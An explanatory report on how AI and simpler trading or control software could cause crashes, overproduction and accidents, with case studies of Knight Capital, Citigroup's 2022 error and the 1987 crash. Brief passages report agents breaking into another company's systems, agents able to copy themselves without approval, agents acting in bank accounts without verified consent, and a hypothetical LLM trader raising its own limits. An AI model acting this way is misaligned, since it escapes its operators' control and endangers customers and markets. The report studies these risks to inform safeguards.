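# Market crashes, overproduction and accidents caused by AI systems: how the failures could happen and what the evidence shows

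## The scenarios and how to test them

An AI accident is unintended harm that results from what an artificial intelligence system did while people relied on it for a task such as trading shares, ordering stock or steering a machine. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses a system for a harmful purpose. Similar accidents predate AI. Factories have used robots since the 1960s and exchanges have accepted orders from computer programs for decades, and both have had accidents that investigators later examined in detail. More of the software now learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and some of it can carry out long tasks, such as a shop's purchasing, with little supervision. How much danger this adds is hard to judge because the evidence is a mix of well-documented disasters with simple automation, laboratory experiments with AI systems, and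 many warnings.

### A crash, a bankruptcy and an injury

Three scenarios come up repeatedly. The stories told here to illustrate them are invented.

In one scenario, forty investment funds each let an AI system sell shares without human approval, and most of the systems run on the same two or three commercial models. A false report that a large bank cannot pay its debts appears on a news feed, and the systems all start selling bank shares within seconds of one another. The price drops, the systems treat the drop as more bad news, and they sell more. Before anyone at the funds has finished reading the story, lenders are demanding cash from the funds that bought shares with borrowed money.

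In one scenario, a garden furniture maker lets an AI system forecast demand, book factory time and buy timber. Shops sell out of chairs during a hot April. The system treats the spike as a trend and orders three summers' worth of chairs through many separate orders, each below the managers' limit for a single order. The summer is wet, and by October the firm has a warehouse full of chairs and owes its bank more than they will sell for.

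In a parcel depot, a robot arm uses cameras and a learned model to tell people from packages. A technician in a brown jacket kneels beside the conveyor, a posture that was rare in the training images. The model classifies him as a package, and the arm swings down. A light barrier should have cut the power, but someone switched it off last month because it kept stopping the line.

Central bankers talk mostly about market crashes. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or a manipulated input might disrupt whole markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He also warned that if many customers gave similar AI assistants control of their savings, the assistants could all move deposits out of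 a shaky bank at once, and the run would be over in minutes. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) notes that Barr was giving his own views, not those of the Fed's board. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, has warned of trading agents that collude, amplify volatility and threaten to leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee also discussed many agents reacting to similar information in its November 2026 assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

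The longest treatment comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body with a similar job. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) considers which known sources of financial crisis could worsen because of each of eleven existing features of AI, including speed, opacity and the reliance of many firms on the same models. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their list is speculative.

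Fed governor Cook (2025) said in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. Some economists are more optimistic and expect machines to improve prices by processing information more accurately than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues answer that this holds only if markets are otherwise perfect, which they are not. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't show whether AI's stabilizing or destabilizing effect is larger.

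None of these warnings is about a firm that buys too many chairs. The overproduction scenario is best known from an extreme version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a very capable machine is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Hall used it in a 2024 speech as an example of what can go wrong with a trading program, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024). A bad forecast is enough to ruin the furniture maker if nobody adds up the orders.

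AI safety researchers have considered physical accidents for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking them, or try using a wet mop on an electrical socket.

### A crash caused by AI systems, and a fall in the price of AI companies

The phrase "AI crash" can refer to two different events. In the first, trading software drives down the price of an asset, possibly within minutes. This could happen to any asset, including wheat or government bonds. The second is a sell-off that happens because investors decide AI companies are worth less than they had thought, and people could do all of the selling.

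Confusing the risk from AI trading programs with the risk from AI companies' valuations makes the first seem better supported than it is. In the Fed's survey of November 2026, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. But the worries listed in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* were cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI investment, and a slowdown in AI earnings that pulls down the whole stock market. The list did not include trading software. Cecchetti and colleagues treat the two risks separately and mention the valuation of AI companies in a footnote as an additional risk.

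The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) examines the share-price scenario. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, and their shares look expensive on some measures. Bank staff modelled a 45% fall in US shares over six quarters, together with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, and estimated a loss of 2.2 percentage points of UK output. UK banks had already come through stress tests at least that severe, and the Bank judged that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, though borrowed money and crowded positions could deepen the fall. In the autumn, the main indices lost around 4–6% in three months on doubts about AI companies, with limited effects on other markets so far, according to The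 Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

The two events could happen together, because many similar trading programs might react at once to bad news about AI companies. Even then, a reader would want to know how much of the fall came from the programs rather than the news.

### Some basic ideas

When reading the evidence, it matters most whether a system follows fixed rules or learned its behaviour from data. A fixed-rule program does what a programmer wrote, such as selling if the price falls below 98. It can be disastrous, but the same input always gives the same output, and an investigator can find the line of code responsible. An AI system learns its behaviour from data. Its makers can test it but mostly cannot tell what it will do by inspecting it, and it has little basis for responding to situations that its training data hardly covered,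 which in finance are the crashes. Language models can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, as Cecchetti and colleagues note. But they, like many others who write on the subject, define AI broadly enough to include ordinary algorithms, and claims that "AI" has already caused market crashes often rest on that definition.

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that has been given tools and takes actions over many steps. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* is by a hydrologist who had never traded anything and who built a trading agent with an AI coding tool. The agent bets on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. It reads news feeds and social media, estimates probabilities, decides how much to stake and sends orders to exchanges around the clock, unsupervised. This is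 one person's account, and he reports no disaster, but it suggests that putting an autonomous trader into a live market now takes very little skill.

Liquidity is how much can be bought or sold without moving the price much. Suppose buyers will take 1,000 shares at £100, another 1,000 at £99, and so on at each pound below. Someone who sells 500 shares gets £100 each. Someone who sells 2,500 uses up the buyers at £100 and £99 and drives the price down to £98. If half the buyers at every price get nervous and withdraw, the same sale drives the price down to £96.

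A feedback loop is a process whose result triggers more of the same action. If every 1% fall leads other traders to sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5%, that second fall causes a third of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if each fall produces a further fall *g* times as large, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the first fall, as long as *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.9, a 1% fall becomes a 10% fall. At *g* = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop stops them, such as new buyers or a trading halt. Thin liquidity raises *g* because each sale moves the price further, so the same programs can trade together harmlessly for years and then do harm when liquidity thins.

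The best-known general theory of such failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by their complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, while in a linear system a fault has visible and expected consequences. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too quickly for people to stop and think, while a loosely coupled system leaves time to improvise. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but fairly linear, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, small faults will occasionally combine into a disaster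 that nobody could have foreseen, however careful the staff. He called these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, though he thought they were uncommon and that most accidents come from the failure of some component.

Perrow's theory fits financial markets rather well. AI systems plausibly make markets more complex, because their behaviour is harder to inspect, and more tightly coupled, because they act faster. The theory also implies that a new safeguard may bring new ways to fail, since it is one more part that can interact with the others. Critics reply that some organisations, such as air traffic control, have run complex and tightly coupled operations for decades with very few disasters. The theory can help identify where surprises might occur, but it gives no frequencies, and it doesn't follow from the theory that AI will crash markets because they are complex and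 tightly coupled.

### Five questions for any scenario

A failure pathway is the chain of steps from a system's action to the harm, including the safeguards that did not stop it. Five questions bring out most of what a story about such a pathway leaves vague:

1. What can the system do without a human?
2. What goes wrong?
3. What spreads the damage?
4. What should stop it?
5. Who bears the loss, and how large is it?

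The first is about what a system is allowed to do as much as what it is able to do. The same model may write recommendations for a human trader or send the orders itself, with very different consequences. Barr said in November 2026 that generative AI was not yet in wide use for autonomous trading, so a scenario that needs forty funds trading this way describes a possible future. Limits on single actions can also mislead. The furniture system had permission to place each order, so it also had permission to place all of them together, though no one had decided to allow that.

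*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) uses two textbook examples of AI failure. The paperclip machine fails because its makers gave it the wrong goal. The other example is an image classifier that recognises a panda but misreads the picture as a gibbon after someone makes changes too small for a person to see. The robot arm in the depot also fails by misreading its input. A market crash, however, may happen without a fault in any single program. Selling on bad news is sensible for one fund but does damage when forty funds do it together, and testing each program separately would not reveal that problem.

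An incident becomes a crisis when something spreads the damage. Cecchetti and colleagues list five ways financial trouble spreads: banks and funds that promise cash on demand while holding assets they cannot quickly sell, many institutions exposed to the same risk, chains of debts between them, reliance on a supplier that nobody can replace, and borrowing. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, is an example of reliance on one supplier. It disabled millions of Windows computers, and people had to repair each one by hand. An injury by a robot usually doesn't spread to others, but it can repeat if the same software runs in a thousand robots.

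Safeguards have to act as fast as the failures they are meant to stop. Requiring a person to approve each order is a strong protection against an agent that acts once an hour, but almost no protection against one that acts a thousand times a second. In Barr's scenario, a bank run that takes minutes would outpace both banks' cash-management routines and regulators' ability to step in. He therefore proposes safeguards that apply before an agent acts: strict identity checks for agents, the customer's explicit consent to each specific action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. A safeguard can also fail if it depends on the system it is meant to check. For example, an AI monitor built on the same model as the AI trader may well share its mistakes.

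The headline figure is often a poor measure of the losses from a failure. When prices plunge and recover within the hour, the fall in market value may be enormous on paper, but the lasting losses fall on those who sold at the bottom, and those who bought from them gain. Unsold chairs keep some value, so their maker doesn't lose everything spent on them. An accident that crushes someone's hand may cause permanent injury. Who bears the losses also affects prevention. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested, so they have reason to take risks whose worst outcomes would fall on lenders or the public.

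### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for any step in a pathway falls into one of four grades. From strongest to weakest, these are a real incident with an AI system, a real incident with simpler automation, an experiment or simulation, and an argument without supporting evidence. This order is a rule of thumb, because a careful experiment with current AI agents may be more informative about them than a thirty-year-old accident with a relay-controlled machine, although only the accident shows that real safeguards failed under real conditions.

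Each step in a scenario gets its own grade, because one scenario often includes steps of every grade. In the crash scenario, for example, fast trading programs have already driven prices down within minutes, most famously in the flash crash of May 2010, though with simpler automation than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues say that flash crashes have so far had limited effects on the financial system, because prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions were affected. They also claim that AI could spread such a crash beyond high-speed traders to the rest of finance, but that claim rests on argument. Experiments can test whether AI agents herd, meaning that they all trade the same way at the same time. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April 2026 that it was running simulations focused on this question, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to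 Financial System* (2026).

Many scenarios include an AI agent acting on real computer systems without authorization, and in 2026 that step moved up to the top grade. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) how agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The harm was digital, and it has yet to be shown that such a break-in can lead to harm in a market or a machine. The Bank of England, citing a METR study from May, noted that the leading companies' internal agents plausibly had the means to install or copy themselves without approval but could not do so robustly. Barr's own example was that large banks had met AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank could verify neither the agent nor the customer's consent. This example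 is weaker than it sounds, because he named no banks and gave no numbers, and some of those customers may have asked their assistant to pay a bill.

### Putting numbers on a chain of steps

Suppose the crash requires five things to happen in the same year: many funds let AI systems sell on their own; the systems interpret a piece of news the same way; their sales set off further sales; neither trading halts nor human supervisors stop the fall in time; and the losses reach firms that owe money to many others. Suppose also that each has a 50% probability, a figure invented only to show the arithmetic. If the steps are independent, like five coin tosses, the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%.

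Independence is a poor assumption here. If half of all years are calm and half are stressed, and each step has a 10% chance in a calm year and a 90% chance in a stressed one, each step still has a 50% chance overall. But if the steps are independent within each kind of year, the chance of all five is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%. That is nearly ten times the 3% that full independence would give. With a gentler split of 30% and 70%, the chance of all five is about 8.5%. The most it could be is 50%, if the steps always happen together or not at all. Dependence can also lower the chance. For example, a halt that triggers more reliably the faster prices fall makes the fourth step less likely once the third has happened.

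The probability of each step in a scenario should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Even then, presentation can mislead. A scenario can look negligible if someone cuts it into many steps and gives each a middling probability, or likely if they tell it as one smooth story. The period also matters. A 3% chance per year adds up to about 46% over twenty years if the years are independent.

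### Incident records

Estimates of this sort would be less arbitrary if there were a count of the accidents. Two public collections try to provide one. The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, usually press articles, and its editors group them into incidents in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The editors define "AI" broadly enough to include the 2010 flash crash. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and sorts them into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. Software writes the monitor's summaries and its reasons for each label. These are marked "AI generated" and carry a notice that they should not be reported as the OECD's official views.

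The results need careful reading because the monitor includes warnings as well as incidents. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* records a warning about trading agents from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank. No incident had occurred, and the monitor labels the entry a hazard. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks* (2026) covers the Bank's concern about the debts and valuations of AI companies, which is unrelated to how AI systems behave. A count of entries on AI and financial markets would include both, so the total would rise when central bankers gave more warnings, even if AI systems caused no more incidents.

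Both collections also miss cases because they depend on the press, and journalists are far more likely to hear about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian than about a fund that absorbs a loss from a bad model. The furniture maker's bankruptcy file would not mention forecasting software. Most near misses go unrecorded. Neither collection records how many systems ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate accident rates. They are good for finding cases, whose details a reader can then check in an investigator's report. Rates have to come from records required by law, such as the crash reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file with US regulators. Some of these companies also publish the miles their cars have driven.

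## One faulty trading program and the limits meant to stop it

Trading programs at individual firms have sent out orders nobody wanted. Two of the best-documented cases happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, in 2012 and at Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022. Both involved simpler, fixed-rule software rather than AI systems. Both firms had safeguards, and regulators later worked out how the errors got past them.

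### From a trading program to the exchange

An order usually passes through several pieces of software on its way to an exchange. A person or a program decides what to trade, such as selling £5 million of a retailer's shares by the end of the day. An order management system records the decision and checks it against the trader's limits. Placing the whole order at once would push the price down, so an execution algorithm splits this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and spreads them out over time. A router then sends each child order to an exchange, which matches it with someone else's order and reports the trade back. Funds that are not members of an exchange trade through a broker that is, and the broker's checks apply to their orders too.

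A firm can catch an error at most of these points. Before an order leaves, software can compare its size and price with preset limits. A hard block stops the order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. Later, software can compare the orders leaving the router with those that went in. The exchange may reject an order that is too large. After a trade, monitoring can only prevent further damage.

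A check on an order can't catch a fault that arises after the check. At Knight, the software that split parent orders into smaller ones went wrong, so a limit on the parent orders couldn't have caught the fault.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

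Knight's router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter originally tracked how many shares of a parent order Knight had traded, so that Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

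In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The firm began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

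The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second.

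Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account that temporarily held trades the systems could not match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they undid the latest change, a common first response to a software failure, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well.

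By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%, so it had probably moved many prices against itself.

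The SEC said the loss caused significant problems with Knight's net capital, the financial cushion that brokers must hold. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### What a hard limit would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. At that average rate, a hard loss limit of $10 million would have cut off the router within the first minute and saved about $450 million. A $50 million limit would have cut it off after about five minutes and saved about $410 million.

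These figures somewhat overstate how well a loss limit would have worked. The losses may not have built up evenly, and some may have come only when Knight sold the shares. Cutting off the router stops new trades, but the firm still has to sell what it has already bought. A loss limit also needs an accurate running estimate of the loss, and Knight's monitoring system gave inaccurate reports that morning.

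A limit on the size of the position is simpler and would probably have taken effect sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew to a combined $6.65 billion, or almost $150 million a minute on average. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that rate, the router would have exceeded the limit in about one second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, which on a $2 million position would have been around $140,000.

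The firm might not have wanted a hard block that low, since the account also held positions from normal business. A block at $100 million would have taken effect in about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been roughly $7 million on the same assumptions.

### Citigroup's basket, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the mistake and the software carried it out. The UK's FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, and the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, both fined the firm. Each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

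On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a trade with a client. The order screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

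One field on the trader's screen happened to make the mistake look correct. It normally showed the value of the basket, but its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

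| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended some orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Some orders were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

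The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value but let the rest through, because they applied to each stock order separately, with a maximum of $2 billion or 200 million shares. A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, which was nearly 70 times the intended sale but would still have stopped this basket.

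The most useful protection was probably that the execution algorithm sold slowly. It was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold only 0.3% of what the trader had entered, though this was still 24 times the intended amount. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order was placed, but it suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

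Human monitoring did little to stop the order. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. As prices fell, the desk's staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. The trader saw an unexpected position in a risk report, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem by e-mail at 9:31.

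A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the sales coincided with the fall, which leaves open how much of it they caused. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two fines came to about £62 million.

### What the rules require of firms

The US already had a rule in force against this sort of failure when Knight failed: the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a fund cannot loosen the checks on its own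 program. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

Because of a drafting error, the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The firm's compliance assessment had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks generated price quotes from leftover test data, and it had responded with changes aimed at that problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the router case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

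*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, contains the main EU requirements. Firms must test trading algorithms in an environment separate from the live one. Before using an algorithm, they must limit the number of instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it may use. Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the live systems, and the firm must record who made and approved material changes to its trading software. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

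Testing each system separately may not be enough. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one but had not tested how an order moved through all of them. That test might have revealed gaps such as the missing limit on a basket.

RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. For this to work, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop a running program from sending new orders, so RTS 6 also says that firms must be able to switch off an algorithm where necessary in stressed markets. Someone still has to decide to use the switch, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

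In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says it expects firms to apply pre-trade limits to both parent and child orders and to check the running total of the child orders, so that an execution algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. This check would have caught Power Peg as soon as it traded more shares than a customer had ordered.

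ESMA also says that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. In an earlier incident, in May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would offset each other. An exchange rejected the purchase because it was above the maximum of €20 million for one order. Staff treated the rejection as a formatting problem, split the purchase in two and sent an order to buy 2 million shares to the closing auction with no price limit. The matching sale did not go through. The price jumped and then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

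### If the faulty program is a learned system

The error in Knight's program was in code that someone could have read, and the SEC says that a retest in 2005 could have found it. A trading program trained on data may have no faulty line to find, so more depends on testing. If the program reacts to a rare pattern of prices by selling everything, tests will reveal the problem only if they include something like that pattern. Retraining on new data may also change behaviour that passed earlier tests.

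ESMA acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI and explains how the existing duties apply. According to its briefing, it would be good practice to consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms already use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design their limits. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which seems hard to do in detail for a large neural network. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, so the protection comes mostly from the trading rules.

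Limits on orders and losses work the same way for learned systems. A check that adds up the value of outgoing orders and blocks anything above $100 million works regardless of why the program sent them, so it would have stopped Power Peg and would also stop a neural network that had misread a headline. This is an inference, since neither Knight nor Citigroup was using a learned system, but it is a strong one as long as the program cannot change the limit. An LLM agent with permission to edit its own settings might raise a limit that kept it from completing its task. The check therefore has to run in separate software that the agent cannot alter. Some published designs for LLM traders have no such check.

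A program that learns by trial and error how to get its orders filled could discover that several small orders go through where a large one fails, much as Citigroup's staff did in 2018. Preventing this would take a limit on the total rather than on each order. Slow losses are harder to stop. A program that loses a little every day on trades of normal size would pass every check on its orders, so the firm would also need a limit on losses over weeks or months. Limits that are too tight will interrupt legitimate trading, and staff will be tempted to loosen them and could then forget to tighten them again, as happened with Citigroup's 5% threshold.

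### Why the firm suffers more than the market

A broker can trade far more than it can afford. In 2012, US rules allowed up to three business days between a trade and payment, so Knight could buy billions of dollars of shares before it had to produce the money. Preset limits tie a firm's orders to its capital. If they are missing or disconnected, a fault can use up the capital before anyone finds the cause. Citigroup, a much larger company, could easily absorb a $48 million loss, but Knight needed a rescue.

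Most of the money lost this way goes to other traders, so the market as a whole loses less. Mistaken orders also aren't based on news about the companies involved. Once other traders realise this, they have a reason to buy the shares that have become too cheap, and trading halts can give them time to do so. Prices tend to recover when the mistaken orders stop. The sharp drop in European indices in May 2022, for example, lasted only a few minutes.

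The direction of the orders matters as well as their size. Knight bought some stocks and sold others, so its effects on the overall market partly cancelled out. Citigroup sold shares in 13 countries at the same time, and a broad index fell by 4%, even though Citigroup's sales were worth less than a quarter of Knight's final positions.

One firm's error could do more lasting harm if the firm went bankrupt owing large sums to others, or if many customers depended on it to trade, as they did on Knight. The harm could also spread if the error pushed prices down and other firms' programs reacted by selling. Stopping the faulty program might then not stop the fall.

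## When many trading programs sell at once

When a falling price causes many firms' programs to sell, no single firm can stop the fall by switching off its own program. Two of the best-studied examples are the US stock market crash of October 1987 and the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The programs in both crashes were simpler than AI systems because they followed fixed rules.

### How selling feeds on itself

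Suppose every $1 billion of sales lowers a share index by 1%, and trading programs together sell $0.5 billion of shares for every 1% the index falls. If an investor sells $1 billion of shares, the index falls 1% and the programs sell $0.5 billion, which lowers the index further and leads them to sell more. The total fall is 2%, twice what the investor's sale would have caused alone.

| Programs' extra sales for each 1% fall | Total fall | Total sales |
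|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | $1bn |
| $0.5bn | 2% | $2bn |
| $0.8bn | 5% | $5bn |
| $0.9bn | 10% | $10bn |
| $0.95bn | 20% | $20bn |
| $1bn or more | no limit in the model | no limit in the model |

Near the threshold, small differences in the programs' extra sales have large effects. A supervisor who estimated those sales at $0.9 billion, and might be wrong by a tenth either way, could not tell whether the market would fall by about 5% or collapse completely.

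Thin liquidity can also push the market over the threshold. If some buyers withdraw, so that $1 billion of sales now lowers the index by 2%, programs that sell $0.5 billion after each 1% fall will cause another 1% fall each time.

The model leaves out two things that can limit a fall in real markets. Programs eventually run out of shares to sell, and bargain hunters may start buying. If bargain hunters buy $0.3 billion for each 1% fall, they offset that much of the programs' selling. But they need time to notice the fall and decide that the shares are a bargain. In the $0.9 billion case, the first ten rounds of selling produce a fall of about 6.5%. Buyers have two working weeks to respond during those rounds if each one takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second.

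### October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses when shares fell. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that computer models calculated how much of a fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The recommended holding of shares went down when prices fell and up when they rose.

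In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $90 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth five times the $10 million gap, or $50 million, and keep the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $5 million and the gap shrinks to $5 million. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund must sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million.

This works well for one fund. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential task force on the crash recalls that investors were hedging $60–90 billion of shares in this way by October 1987. If $75 billion of funds had followed the simplified rule, they would have had to sell about $15 billion after a 10% fall, or $1.5 billion for each 1%. Nobody knew how much selling the market could absorb before a runaway fall began. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street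 Journal* reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because trading them was cheaper than trading the shares. Heavy selling could make the futures cheaper than the shares in the index. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, then bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall in prices from the futures exchange in Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange.

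The decline began with ordinary news on Wednesday 14 October, when investors learned of a large US trade deficit and of a proposal in Congress to end tax breaks that had encouraged takeovers. By Friday the S&P 500 had fallen more than 9% in a week. The insurers had not yet sold as much as their models required, and some other institutions expected those further sales and decided to sell first.

On Monday 19 October, so many sell orders arrived that many New York shares did not open on time. At 10 a.m., shares making up 30% of the S&P 500's value were still not trading, so the published index used Friday's prices for them and was too high. Arbitrageurs sold shares to profit from the apparent gap between the index and its futures, then found that they had received far less than they expected. The insurers sold in both markets throughout the day. One large institution sold $1.1 billion of shares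 in thirteen batches. The S&P 500 lost about 20% that day and its futures lost 29%. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

The task force, chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's sales in the futures market, not counting sales by market makers, the traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell. According to *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, perhaps the most widely held explanation was the cascade theory, which holds that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together turned a moderate decline into a crash.

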